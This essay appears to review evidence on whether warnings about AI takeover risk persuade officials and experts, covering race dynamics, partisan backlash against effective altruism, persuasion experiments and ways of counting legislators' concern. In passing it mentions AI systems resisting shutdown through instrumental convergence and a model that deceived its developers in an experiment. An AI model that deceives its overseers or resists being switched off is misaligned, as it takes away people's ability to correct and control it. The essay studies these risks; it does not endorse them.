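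His main example is OpenAI, which Altman and others founded in 2015 to build advanced AI safely. That same year, Altman called superhuman AI a threat to humanity. In 2021, a group that had left OpenAI partly over safety concerns founded Anthropic. *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, an Economist leading article carried by Hindustan Times, says effective altruists helped start both companies because they believed that people who understood the danger should control the technology. It concludes that they probably accelerated AI by creating more laboratories and therefore more competition.

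Grace's game of two developers can show how a warning might do this. In her version, there is a 50 per cent chance of disaster if either developer builds, and each holds back as long as it expects the other to. Suppose a warning convinces both that the chance is 60 per cent, but also that the technology is twice as valuable, so that a lone builder takes 20 units from its rival instead of ten. A developer who expects the other to hold back now has a 40 per cent chance of winning 20 units, worth eight on average. Subtracting six units for the risk of disaster and one for the cost of building leaves a gain of one unit, so it builds. Both developers therefore stop holding back, although they are more frightened than before. To hold back again, they would have to put the chance of disaster above about 63 per cent.

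One reply is that, in the same game, neither developer would build at any level of risk if both believed that nobody could control the system, because the winner would then take nothing from the loser. The effect of a warning therefore depends on its content. Telling decision-makers that AI is powerful and dangerous in the wrong hands invites a race, but convincing them that whoever builds it will lose control of it does not. Segerie's list of five beliefs includes the second message, that the companies cannot reliably control what they are building.

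Rivalry with China makes it harder to get warnings about AI risk across. Shazeda Ahmed, who led the study of the safety community, has since argued that the community's sense of urgency is self-sustaining and owes a great deal to American hostility towards China. The description of the podcast episode *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed* mentions the fear that an authoritarian country will build AGI first and destroy everyone. An official with that fear can take any warning as a reason to speed up. Mike Johnson responded to the alarm in September by saying emergency legislation would make the United States lose the race. However, American politicians talked like this long before Coxon resigned, so their reaction doesn't show that the warnings made them more competitive.

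Segerie accepts part of Ngo's argument but thinks the danger lies in raising awareness without asking for anything. Advocates now have specific requests, including the enforcement of existing European and state laws. The AI race is also well under way. In 2015 an ambitious investor could learn something new about the power of AI from a warning, but by 2026 he had already heard it from technology companies. Google already owned DeepMind when OpenAI began, so some kind of race was likely even without people worried about safety. Those people may well have sped it up, but by how much is a guess. Ngo's point applies most to places where officials haven't yet thought of AI as a source of national power, so campaigners there have more reason to worry about it than those in Washington.

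### Bad laws and party lines

Dean Ball takes superintelligence fairly seriously but doesn't want governments to act on it early. In Segerie's summary, Ball thinks that a bias towards action locks in bad rules, and that the US government is incompetent and self-serving enough to make light regulation safer. A law passed in alarm creates an agency, and the companies and lawyers who adapt to the law then defend it. If AI develops differently from what the drafters expected, the country is left with rules for the wrong technology. Dafoe's prediction that plans drafted many years ahead will almost certainly fail also supports waiting.

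Segerie replies that the disagreement is about the probability of catastrophe, which Ball thinks is low. A law that removed a tenth of the risk would lower a 45 per cent chance of an AI takeover by 4.5 percentage points, which would justify a lot of bad regulation. If the chance were one per cent, the same law would lower it by only 0.1 percentage points, and the damage from locking in poor rules could easily outweigh that benefit.

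This reply assumes that a bad law still reduces the risk. But a law could also make catastrophe more likely, for instance by satisfying politicians who would otherwise have passed a better one later. In that case, a high probability of catastrophe makes a premature law more harmful, and Segerie's argument becomes a reason not to pass one. The answer then depends on whether early laws usually lead to better ones or take their place, which can't be inferred from either man's estimate of the danger.

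Ball's argument is also stronger against hasty bills than against persuasion. An official who understands the danger can decide to wait, and may be better at spotting a poor proposal. But campaigners don't control what frightened politicians do. Within a few days in September, members of Congress proposed a kill switch, a new agency and a ban.

Early persuasion could also make AI risk a partisan issue. If voters associate fear of AI with one party, politicians in the other have a reason to dismiss it whatever the evidence. In mid-September 2026 the Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Forlini reports in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (2026) that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of trying to strong-arm the military, and that his under secretary for research, Emil Michael, called its ideology dangerous.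 According to Mother Jones' *The Trump administration's hard-on for AI, explained* (2026), Trump said the people who warned that AI would destroy the world were the same ones who had warned about climate change. Climate change is the example campaigners fear most, because American opinion on it divides sharply by party.

A White House memo accused effective altruists of caring more about shrimp than about families. David Sacks said that groups linked to them formed a "Doomer Industrial Complex", according to Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). The movement is easy to attack because 70 per cent of its members leaned left in a 2024 survey that Forlini cites, and one of its best-known donors, Sam Bankman-Fried, is in prison for fraud.

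Peter Singer, the philosopher whose work inspired effective altruism, replied in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz* that the administration had misunderstood the movement. He cited the charity evaluator GiveWell's estimate that donations to its recommended charities will save more than 340,000 lives. This is a good defence of effective altruists, but it doesn't help a Republican senator explain why she agrees with them about AI.

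The attacks don't seem to have calmed the public. A Politico poll found that 63 per cent of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, and Forlini says hostility to AI appeared to have grown since the attacks began. But to tell whether Republicans and Democrats are moving apart, we would need each party's answers to the same question from before and after September, not a national total. The effect of the attacks is also hard to separate from that of Coxon's warning, which people were hearing at the same time.

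Some political figures still cooperate across party lines on AI. Hawley kept working with Blumenthal, Steve Bannon shared a stage with Bernie Sanders, and members of both parties joined the new House caucus on AI safety after the election. The movement also has enemies on the left. The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* objects to the power of the movement's rich donors and says its philosophy has given technology billionaires a moral excuse for accumulating wealth. So far, critics have targeted a particular network more than the idea that AI is dangerous.

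Part of the backlash also has a cause unrelated to persuasion campaigns. The administration had been feuding with Anthropic because the company refused to let the military use its models for some purposes, and Hegseth's complaint about strong-arming fits that dispute. AI policy could become much more partisan than it is, since Hawley and Blumenthal still write bills on it together. Segerie is therefore too quick to dismiss the worry about partisanship on the grounds that AI policy is already partisan. The backlash gives campaigners a reason to find messengers with no connection to effective altruism, especially conservatives.

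## Whether evidence and argument change the minds of officials and experts

Supporters of the four views disagree about facts as well as tactics. They dispute whether anyone can persuade elites, whether outsiders can measure what elites believe, whether norms last once following them requires sacrifices, how much of any change a campaign caused, and whether officials who believe in the danger make better decisions. Persuasion comes first because if nobody can persuade elites, the other questions hardly matter.

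Most of what campaigners know about persuading officials comes from their own meetings, such as García Martínez's briefings of British parliamentarians, and nobody knows what the politicians would have done without those meetings. Researchers have used experiments to estimate the difference that persuasion makes, though on subjects far from AI.

### A session for Brazilian mayors

The best evidence that information can change what a government does comes from an experiment with Brazilian mayors. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, worked with Brazil's national confederation of municipalities, which was holding a convention for newly elected mayors in late 2016. From a sample of 1,818 mayors due to attend, they randomly invited 881 to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. An instructor explained what such letters contain and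 how well they had worked in earlier studies, answered questions, and handed out a short written summary. Mayors who came gave up another session or a chance to meet colleagues.

Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who didn't know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities and asked whether they sent reminders. In the group without invitations, 32 per cent did. Attending the session raised that figure by an estimated 10.3 percentage points (standard error 5.3), so the true effect could plausibly be anything from about zero to 21 points. Only 38 per cent of the invited mayors attended, so being invited raised adoption by about four points on average.

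The session also changed beliefs. The instructor had told mayors that reminders raise tax compliance by about 12 per cent. When interviewers later asked for estimates of the effect, officials in the comparison group were off by about seven points on average. Attending reduced that error by 1.4 points, or a fifth. Tax officials' estimates improved about as much as mayors' did, so some mayors must have passed the information on to their staff.

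Mayors in their last permitted term were about as likely to attend and to adopt the letters as mayors who could run again. This is slight evidence against the idea that politicians respond only to votes. But only about one mayor in six was in a last term, too few to rule out a moderate difference.

Hjort and colleagues cannot say how much of the effect came from the research itself. Some mayors may have acted just because they learned that reminder letters exist, and a recommendation from an organisation they trusted might have worked as well without the research. This matters less to a campaigner than to an economist, because the campaigner wants to know whether officials act after a short meeting, and some of these mayors did.

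The researchers chose reminder letters partly because they were an easy case. Mayors already wanted more tax revenue, and several randomised trials, two of them in Latin America, had measured the letters' effects. The letters cost little and did not offend anyone important. Mayors could order them on their own authority and see the money arrive before the next election.

Safeguards against loss of control have none of these advantages. No trial has measured how much a given safeguard reduces the risk, because the catastrophe has never happened. If the safeguard works, the official who backed it will see no result. A single MP can't order it, and the companies that would pay for it will object. A 45-minute briefing on AI risk is therefore unlikely to change as many decisions as the session on letters did. The comparison is fairer for a modest request, such as asking a minister to have companies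 report accidents, than for a request to support a ban on superintelligence.

### How officials weigh a new finding

Hjort and colleagues also studied how officials form beliefs, in an experiment with 764 people, mostly mayors, from 579 municipalities. Each estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own municipality, saw the result of one study from Jamaica, Colombia or the United States, and then estimated again. On average, they moved about a third of the way from their first estimate towards the study's result. For example, an official who expected a gain of 10 points and then read about a gain of 40 would have ended up near 20. About a quarter didn't change their estimate.

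These officials did not favour findings that agreed with what they already thought. They gave larger studies more weight, but far less extra weight than statistics would justify: a study eleven times the size of another got less than twice the weight. The whole exercise took only minutes, so it can't show whether the new estimates lasted.

Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, found more bias in a similar group. They surveyed officials, aid-agency staff and researchers at week-long workshops run by the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank, where 162 of the 526 eligible people took part. They also surveyed staff at the two banks' headquarters. Participants assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a development programme, then did so again after seeing new results. The experimenters randomly varied how good and how precise those results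 were.

Before seeing new evidence, the officials expected larger effects than the researchers did and were more certain about them, although they knew less about the programmes. Everyone then tended to give more weight to good news than to bad, and paid too little attention to how uncertain a result was. Together, these errors could lead someone to expect an effect almost 10 per cent larger than a perfect reasoner with the same starting beliefs would. The range they were 95 per cent sure contained the true effect would also be 31 per cent too narrow. Researchers were about as prone to these errors as officials were.

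If officials neglect uncertainty about AI in the same way, an adviser told that the chance of an AI takeover is 45 per cent may treat the figure as much firmer than Greenblatt, who produced it, did. She may also treat a confident denial as firmer than it is. Vivalt and Coville found that people took better account of precision when they saw a study's sample size instead of a confidence interval. That remedy isn't available for a forecast that rests on argument, which has no sample size.

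A bias towards good news would be worse for people who give warnings, because officials would give reassurance more weight than alarm. But good news in this experiment meant that an aid programme worked better than expected, which is very different from learning that humanity is safe. The Brazilian officials did not show this bias, so it may not be general.

### Evidence on a question with two sides

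Reminder letters are not an election issue in Brazil. *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues, 2017) examines how politicians handle evidence on an issue they do fight over. Danish city councillors regularly decide whether private firms should provide services such as child care and care for the elderly, and the left and right have argued about this for decades. All 2,445 of Denmark's city councillors were invited to take a survey in November 2014, and 954 did.

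In the survey, councillors first said whether they preferred public or private provision. They then read invented figures on the performance of two suppliers and judged which had done better. The figures took some effort to read but had only one correct interpretation. The suppliers were labelled A and B for some councillors, and public and private for others.

Councillors who saw the political labels tended to misread figures that went against their preference. In a further experiment, Baekgaard and colleagues gave some councillors more evidence, all of which pointed to the same supplier. The councillors' prior attitudes then affected their answers even more, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Ordinary Danes who took the same survey two years later responded in much the same way.

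In an account of this kind of experiment for general readers, Christensen and Moynihan report that Danish politicians were good at picking the better supplier when the figures had no political label. Someone who wants to persuade officials about AI therefore needs to know whether those officials already see AI as a left-right issue.

In late 2024 and early 2025, most of the British parliamentarians whom García Martínez met were only somewhat familiar with AI, so few are likely to have had a firm position to defend. They were probably more like the councillors who compared suppliers A and B. An American official who has heard the president call AI risk a hoax is more like a councillor who sees the words "public" and "private". Another study of AI models that deceive their users could strengthen whatever she already believes. The experiment with councillors therefore gives some support to the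 fear of partisanship, and is a reason to talk to officials before their party takes a side.

The Danish study didn't test the kind of repetition Segerie recommends. He wants officials to hear the message over months from people who don't depend on one another, while the councillors saw extra figures all at once from a source they didn't know. Two of the researchers, Dahlmann and Petersen, expect evidence to have little short-term effect. But in *Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs*, they say they believe few Danish politicians could deny clear evidence for years and still seem credible enough to win elections. They point to evidence on global warming, which has gradually persuaded millions of people. Their experiments didn't test this long-term effect, and persuasion that takes decades would be too slow for anyone who expects superintelligence within a few years.

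The survey also demanded less care than a real decision does. A councillor loses nothing by misreading a table in an online survey. Before signing a contract, she would have officials to correct her and opponents eager to point out the mistake.

### What AI researchers know and whether reading moves them

Officials who can't judge a technical argument often ask a scientist, so AI researchers' views affect what officials believe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey emailed to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. About two-thirds of the 111 respondents were academics, a sixth worked in industry, and just under a tenth were safety researchers, most of whom came from a fellowship programme in Cambridge.

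Many of these experts didn't know basic ideas from AI safety. One of these ideas is instrumental convergence, the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as staying in operation, whatever their final aim. It is a large part of why some people expect AI systems to resist being switched off. Of the respondents, 63 per cent had never come across the term or had only heard of it, and 21 per cent knew it fairly well or well. (The survey's abstract mistakenly gives 21 per cent as the share who had heard of it at all.) A third had at most heard of the alignment problem.

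Their opinions were less settled than the public argument suggests. 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 per cent agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so some must have agreed with both. 35 per cent thought we can always turn AI systems off if they behave badly. Among those who knew about scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 per cent held this belief, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

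Field infers that some scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. If so, explaining the basic ideas would greatly reduce it. But people already worried about AI have more reason to learn the vocabulary, and safety researchers are bound to know it and to be worried. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was also weak, at −0.23, so familiarity predicts only about 5 per cent of the variation in that opinion.

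The survey included a small experiment that comes closer to testing persuasion. Each expert read one of four texts, chosen at random: an explanation of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook; Bill Joy's older warning about dangerous technologies, *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*; a dramatic account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher; or an ordinary magazine article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Experts rated the same nine statements about AI before and after reading. They became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. They liked Russell's text best, though it didn't change their ratings measurably more than the others did.

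This is weaker evidence than it seems, because only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each text. Comparing the final answers of two groups that small would reliably detect only a difference of about 0.85 standard deviations or more, which would be very large for five minutes' reading. Comparing each person's answers before and after reading is more sensitive, but still not sensitive enough to detect a small effect. The experiment makes a dramatic change in views unlikely, but a good article might still change a few minds in a hundred.

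### Forecasters who argued for weeks

Short readings leave no time for objections and replies. The Forecasting Research Institute, an American organisation that studies how people make predictions, gave participants much longer in a tournament on existential risk in the summer and autumn of 2022. Of the 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events over the next year or so, and the other 80 were mostly experts on particular dangers, including AI. They made forecasts, joined teams, read one another's reasoning and tried to persuade one another.

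Months of argument did little to bring the estimates of superforecasters and AI experts closer together. By the end, the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, while the median AI expert put it at 3 per cent, about eight times as high.

In 2023 the institute tried again with a smaller group and a narrower subject. It recruited 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it, and had them spend eight weeks reading, talking and looking for the questions that divided them. These were their median estimates of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100:

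| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **Concerned** | 25% | 20% |
| **Sceptical** | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Both groups moved only slightly towards each other, and the concerned group's estimate was still more than 150 times the sceptics'. The sceptics knew the arguments well after eight weeks, so unfamiliarity probably doesn't explain most of their scepticism. The institute's researchers attributed much of the remaining gap to deeper differences in outlook, such as how quickly people expect the world to change and how much they trust a long chain of reasoning about something unprecedented.

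Neither exercise is a good guide to how a minister who has never thought about the subject would respond. The institute chose the participants in the second one because they already disagreed strongly, and they had written down numbers they might not have wanted to abandon. Both exercises are also old by the standards of AI. The tournament finished a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the debate took place long before AI agents broke into Hugging Face. Some participants may have changed their minds since then because of what AI systems have done, which is evidence they didn't have at the time.

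### Ten minutes on a doorstep

Segerie claims that a single conversation achieves almost nothing. He supports this with a finding from American canvassing that a ten-minute doorstep conversation shifts attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations. The figure is correct and comes from *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019), which studied attitudes to immigrants living in the United States without authorisation.

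In 2018, researchers recruited 7,870 voters in Tennessee and California for what looked like an unrelated series of surveys and randomly divided them into three groups. Canvassers then went door to door and reached 2,374 of these voters. In the first group, canvassers asked for the voter's opinion without judging it, told a story about an immigrant they knew, and asked about a time when someone had shown the voter compassion. They also corrected misconceptions and gave arguments. The second group heard the corrections and arguments without the stories. The third had a short chat about something else.

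The complete conversation, which averaged 11 minutes, produced the shift of 0.08 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely opinions are spread. A shift of 0.08 would move someone from the exact middle of the population to a position more favourable than about 53 per cent of it. In concrete terms, the average share of pro-immigrant policies that voters strongly supported rose from 29 to 33 per cent. The effect was still visible about four and a half months later, although the conversations took place during an election campaign in which President Trump was attacking immigrants.

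Segerie describes this as nudging someone from "somewhat opposed" to "slightly less opposed". That may be how it worked, but the average would have been the same if one voter in ten had moved by 0.8 standard deviations and the rest hadn't moved at all. A campaigner who needs a few committed allies would much prefer the second pattern.

The 0.08 figure also includes people who opened the door and then refused to talk. Among those who talked, Kalla and Broockman estimate an effect of 0.12. Their earlier study of attitudes to transgender people, published in 2016, found 0.16 overall and 0.22 among those who talked, while a telephone version produced 0.04. So 0.08 is a typical result for this method, not an upper limit.

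The group that heard only corrections and arguments shifted by just 0.02, which could easily have been chance. This is more troubling for campaigners than the small size of the main effect, because a briefing on AI consists largely of arguments. In *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?*, Kalla and Broockman (2023) later separated the kinds of story that canvassers had used together and found support for "perspective-getting", which means hearing about the experience of someone from the group in question. AI risk has no such group. The nearest equivalent might be a researcher like Coxon explaining why he left his job, which may partly explain why his resignation got so much attention.

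There are several reasons not to apply 0.08 to a minister's adviser. Psychologists expect views about immigrants to resist argument because they are strong, long-held and tied to people's identity. An adviser who has never considered the risk of losing control of AI has no such attachment to her view of it. She also agreed to the meeting, and her job includes learning about problems the minister might face. The Brazilian mayors were in that position, and they responded to a presentation of findings and advice. Adoption rose from 32 to 42 per cent, or about 0.22 standard deviations, which is nearly twice the shift among voters who had the full conversation on immigration. Both estimates are imprecise, and the first measures what governments did, while the second is based on survey answers.

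Other differences make the adviser harder to persuade. A voter can change her mind in private without consequences, but an adviser who becomes convinced has to tell her minister something that sounds strange. She also has many other priorities and will soon hear from lobbyists. We also don't know how much repeated conversations add. The canvassers spoke to each voter only once, so their experiment can't show whether five conversations would have five times the effect of one or only slightly more.

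### Which beliefs move, and how long they stay moved

These experiments suggest that officials change their estimates fairly readily when a question is factual and nonpartisan. The Brazilian officials moved their estimates a third of the way toward a new finding within minutes, and mayors who attended the session on letters still had somewhat more accurate beliefs a year or two later. Strongly held attitudes can also change, but only slightly, and the canvassing studies measured such changes for at most about half a year. People who already had a worked-out position on AI risk hardly changed it, even after weeks of discussion with intelligent opponents.

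Campaigners want officials to accept both factual claims and judgements. An official can quickly check that AI companies say they haven't solved alignment, or that a model deceived its developers in an experiment, and she will probably accept both facts. Deciding whether such facts imply a serious chance of extinction requires judgement about things nobody has seen, and the forecasters continued to disagree widely about this. An official can therefore learn several accurate facts from a briefing and still not be alarmed. The experiment by Hoes and Gilardi fits this pattern, since headlines about extinction only slightly changed readers' views of AI's capacity for catastrophe, and the two researchers measured the change straight away.

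Nobody appears to have published a randomised trial of AI-risk briefings for legislators. ControlAI's success in signing up British parliamentarians is encouraging, but without a comparison group we don't know how many would have signed if they had been sent a letter and given no briefing.

Such a trial would be feasible. If 5 per cent of legislators would speak publicly about extinction within a year anyway, and a briefing raised this to 15 per cent, researchers would need about 140 briefed legislators and 140 others who had agreed to a meeting but were still waiting for it. ControlAI's one employee in Canada briefed 89 lawmakers in about half a year. At that rate, one person could brief 140 in under ten months. The main difficulty is that legislators talk to one another. If briefed legislators convinced those still waiting, the trial would show little difference between the groups even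 though the briefings had worked.

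## How to measure what decision-makers believe

A trial of this kind would count the legislators who speak publicly about extinction, because public speech is easy to check. But legislators don't always say what they believe. Researchers and campaigners have tried to find out what decision-makers believe by sending them questionnaires, searching their public statements, collecting their signatures and interviewing them in private. These methods can give different results about how worried the same person is.

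### Asking officials directly

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of elected officials from US counties, municipalities and townships before and after ChatGPT came out. The researchers put the same questions to 524 officials in spring 2022 and to 504 in May and June 2023.

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| **Government should regulate AI** | 56% | 74% |
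| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| **AI's overall impact up to 2100 will be negative** | 35% | 55% |
| **AI's overall impact up to 2100 will be positive** | 37% | 22% |

Support for regulation rose by 18 points, only about six of which could be due to chance differences between the two samples. The gap between the parties fell from 32 points to 16. Democrats and Republicans had fairly similar expectations of what AI would do, but disagreed more about what the government should do about it.

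The survey could still exaggerate how many officials changed their minds, because they choose whether to answer. Suppose 56 per cent of all local officials favoured regulation in both years, but after ChatGPT's release these supporters became twice as likely as other officials to answer a survey about AI. Then 72 per cent of respondents would favour regulation, although nobody had changed their mind. A difference in response rates that large is unlikely, but a smaller one would still inflate the result.

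Many of the officials who answered had probably given AI little thought. Fifty-two per cent felt too poorly informed to make decisions about it, and 57 per cent thought they were unlikely to have to in the next few years. Someone in that position may form an opinion only to answer a survey. The answers also don't show what the officials feared. The question about 2100 concerned AI's overall impact, so an official who expected mass unemployment and one who expected extinction would have given the same answer.

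A question that mentions AI can't measure how salient AI is to respondents, because it has already brought the subject up. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* illustrates this with polls of the American public. In YouGov's polls, the share who expected AI to affect society negatively rose from 34 per cent in December 2024 to 47 per cent in June 2025. But when Gallup asked people to name the country's most important problem, only about 1 per cent named AI. A survey of officials should therefore begin with an open question about their priorities and mention AI only afterwards.

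Small changes in a question's wording can also have large effects on the answers, even among experts. In 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences (Grace et al., *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). One group estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Their median answer was 5 per cent. Another group estimated the chance that human inability to control AI would cause the same outcome, and their median was 10 per cent. The second probability can't be higher than the first, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such a disaster. Mentioning a specific cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine.

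The same survey asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and when every occupation would become fully automatable. The researchers gave a 50 per cent chance of the first by 2047 and of the second only by 2116, although the two events sound nearly the same. A campaigner could therefore make researchers seem alarmed or complacent by choosing which result to quote. Wording probably matters at least as much when the respondents are officials who have barely considered the subject. An official's answer is therefore most informative when we can compare it with earlier answers to exactly the same question.

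Another problem with surveying national legislators is that there are few of them. Pollsters such as YouGov and Savanta regularly question panels of around 100 British MPs, and a campaigner can pay to add a question. With 100 of the 650 MPs answering, a result near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about nine points. Two such polls would have to differ by about 13 points before we could be fairly confident that opinion had moved. An MP may also have an aide fill in the questionnaire. In the United States, Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes surveyed senior congressional aides for *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2019), and only about 100 replied.

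### Counting what members of Congress say

Using public statements avoids the problem of people who don't answer, since a researcher can look up every member of Congress. Segerie's figure of 40 members comes from a tracker kept by the AI Policy Network, a Washington group that lobbies on advanced AI. The tracker counts sitting members who have publicly discussed AGI or loss of control. Segerie also gives another tally of 39 members, of whom 18 were Republicans and 21 were Democrats.

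A member can easily qualify for such a list. At a June 2025 hearing on AI held by the House committee on competition with China, Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix* and described its rogue machines as a form of AGI. He then warned that China was making an all-out push to dominate AGI (US Congress, 2025). His speech counts as a discussion of AGI whether he was more afraid of the machines or of China.

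Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes another Democrat at the hearing, Jill Tokuda, who asked whether a country that lost control of its AI could create an independent actor that everyone would have to contend with. She was questioning Mark Beall, who had just testified about the dangers of superintelligence. Beall works for the AI Policy Network, so the group that counts such remarks also helps to prompt them. We also can't tell from one question to a witness whether Tokuda kept thinking about loss of control after the hearing.

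A separate count found a much lower number. For *What Washington says about AGI*, a blogger spent a few hundred dollars having one AI model search for every member's statements on AI and another score them. The post counts roughly 20 members who took AGI seriously and names 21. Seven of these were mainly or only worried about losing a race, usually to China. The other 14 had shown some concern about the technology itself, though the post describes several of them as only partly concerned. Tokuda is one of the 14, based on public statements that the post calls very limited.

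The scores are noisy, as the blogger says. In the quotation given for Eric Burlison, a Republican, he calls AI one of the century's most consequential technological changes, which he could have said without believing in AGI. The search also found no substantial quotations from 151 members, who may have no opinion or may discuss it only with colleagues.

The number of concerned members before September 2026 was 40, about 20, 14 or three (Segerie's champions), depending on the counting rule. None of these counts is wrong, but a campaigner who switches between rules could report a change that didn't happen.

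Lists of this kind also miss changes in people already on them. Bernie Sanders is on the list of 21 with a remark that the fear of AI running the world was "not quite so outrageous" as people had thought. On 3 September 2026 he proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls him the first prominent American politician to do so. A yes-or-no tracker would record both positions the same way.

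The tracker would also keep a member on the list who asked one question in 2025 and never raised the subject again. Because it covers only sitting members, its total could fall when the new Congress meets in January 2027, even if no one has become less worried. A better tracker would record how many members raise loss of control each quarter, what they say, and whether a witness or reporter brought it up first.

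### When members see their label

Politicians may describe their views differently once they know someone is recording them. For NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI*, the journalist Anusha Mathur collected public statements and bills and classified 256 members as generally critical of AI, generally positive or mixed. She then emailed the members to ask whether they agreed. Ten gave interviews and 38 more sent statements.

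Democratic press officers were anxious about the word "critical". They told her that their bosses had nuanced views and also cared about innovation, and she moved about a dozen Democrats to another category. For example, Dave Min of California had said at a roundtable that without proper thought about AI "we're going to have a revolution on our hands". After her email, he sent a statement that praised AI's exciting innovations before mentioning its dangers. Only one Republican office asked for a change, to make clear that its boss was very positive.

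In Mathur's final count, nearly 70 per cent of Republicans were positive and nearly 60 per cent of Democrats were critical. The blogger's search found no obvious party difference in who takes AGI seriously. These results are compatible because a Republican can expect AGI soon and still want the government not to interfere. The local officials also agreed more about AI's effects than about policy. A tracker should therefore record what a member expects from AI separately from what she wants done about it.

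We can't know whether Min's first statement or his second was closer to his real view. Politicians have reason to use strong language at a roundtable among colleagues and to be cautious in a database that donors and reporters will read. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, from Rep. Dave Min's office, reports that Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked a panel of experts whether the AI race meant that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Someone who only read bills and press releases would miss frank remarks like this.

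### 1,534 submissions to the United Nations

Segerie's team searched the submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue for exact strings of letters. They found "cyber" in 518 submissions, or 34 per cent, but "superintelligence" in only 15, "artificial general intelligence" in another 15, and "takeover" in one. Segerie counts only 32 submissions, about 2 per cent, that discuss biological risk.

Part of this contrast comes from the search terms. A search for "cyber" also finds "cybersecurity", "cyberattack" and "cyberspace", while a search for "artificial general intelligence" misses writers who use "AGI", and one for "takeover" misses "AI could take over". An exact match can also count a submission that mentions superintelligence only to dismiss it.

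The reader who had an AI model go through every submission was trying to correct for this, and the quotations the model extracted show why searching for keywords is not enough. One sentence in MIRI's submission is about systems that act in ways their developers "cannot reliably predict, audit, or correct", which clearly describes loss of control without using any of the search terms. The African Union wrote about AI that might deceive people to avoid being shut down.

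The model flagged 108 submissions, or 7 per cent, for concerns about loss of control, while Segerie found only about nine, or 0.6 per cent, that mentioned extinction or something similar. These counts can both be right, because people can worry about loss of control without expecting extinction. For example, a writer might fear that engineers will be unable to correct a faulty system, but expect nothing worse than a long power cut. Extinction is only one possible result of losing control, so we would expect fewer people to mention it even if everyone wrote exactly what they thought.

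The two figures also come from different searches. Segerie reread only the 64 submissions that his own tool had tagged as about AI that pursues its own goals, so he would have missed any discussion of extinction in the others. If the share he found among those 64 were the same among the 108, there would be about 15 such submissions, or 1 per cent, and his broad conclusion would still hold.

The 7 per cent figure is uncertain because nobody has published a check of the model's accuracy. If the model wrongly flagged 2 per cent of the submissions that didn't discuss loss of control, about 29 of the 108 would be mistakes. One example, from South Korea's AI safety institute, is about tipping points after which regulation might come too late. This could refer to loss of control, but it could equally refer to a technology that has spread too widely to regulate. Two people could measure the error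 rate in a few days by reading 100 flagged and 200 unflagged submissions without seeing the model's labels.

Segerie interprets the silence about extinction as self-censorship, which he has seen in groups he knows. But an organisation that has never thought about extinction wouldn't mention it either, so a word count can't show which organisations censored themselves. Most of those who wrote to the UN don't make government policy, so the count is better evidence of what diplomats were likely to read than of what diplomats believed.

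### Signatures in the British Parliament

A signature is clearer than a remark at a hearing, because everyone who signs agrees to the same words. ControlAI collected 125 signatures from British parliamentarians in the 16 months to 5 May 2026. According to lgonza, 93 came from Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 from the devolved legislatures.

To judge how persuasive the briefings were, we need to know how many people heard one and didn't sign. Published figures suggest very different success rates. García Martínez reported that about one in three of the people she briefed agreed to support the campaign. In February 2026, *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* reported 112 supporters and more than 150 lawmakers briefed, which looks like a success rate of about 75 per cent. ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* lists more than 200 parliamentarians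 briefed and over 110 British supporters, but the count of parliamentarians seems to include other countries.

lgonza reports more than 160 meetings and a conversion rate of about 48.5 per cent. This rate covers only politicians who weren't already supporters before their meeting, and it leaves out anyone who signed by email or before the meeting began. If all 160 meetings had been with a different unconvinced parliamentarian, they would have produced about 78 signatures. The other 47 people must have signed by some other route. Emails from constituents account for perhaps five to ten of them. Dividing 125 by 160 therefore greatly overstates what a briefing achieves.

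Even the 48.5 per cent figure leaves out everyone who ignored ControlAI's emails, and they would probably have been harder to persuade. Publishing the number of parliamentarians invited would give a more useful denominator.

To judge whether 125 signatures is a lot, lgonza compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. The yearly rates in this table follow from the totals and durations:

| Campaign | Who joined | Time | Per year | What joining meant |
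|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | 94 | Signing a statement on superintelligence |
| Zero Hour | 246 MPs and peers | 5.5 years | 45 | Backing a climate and nature bill |
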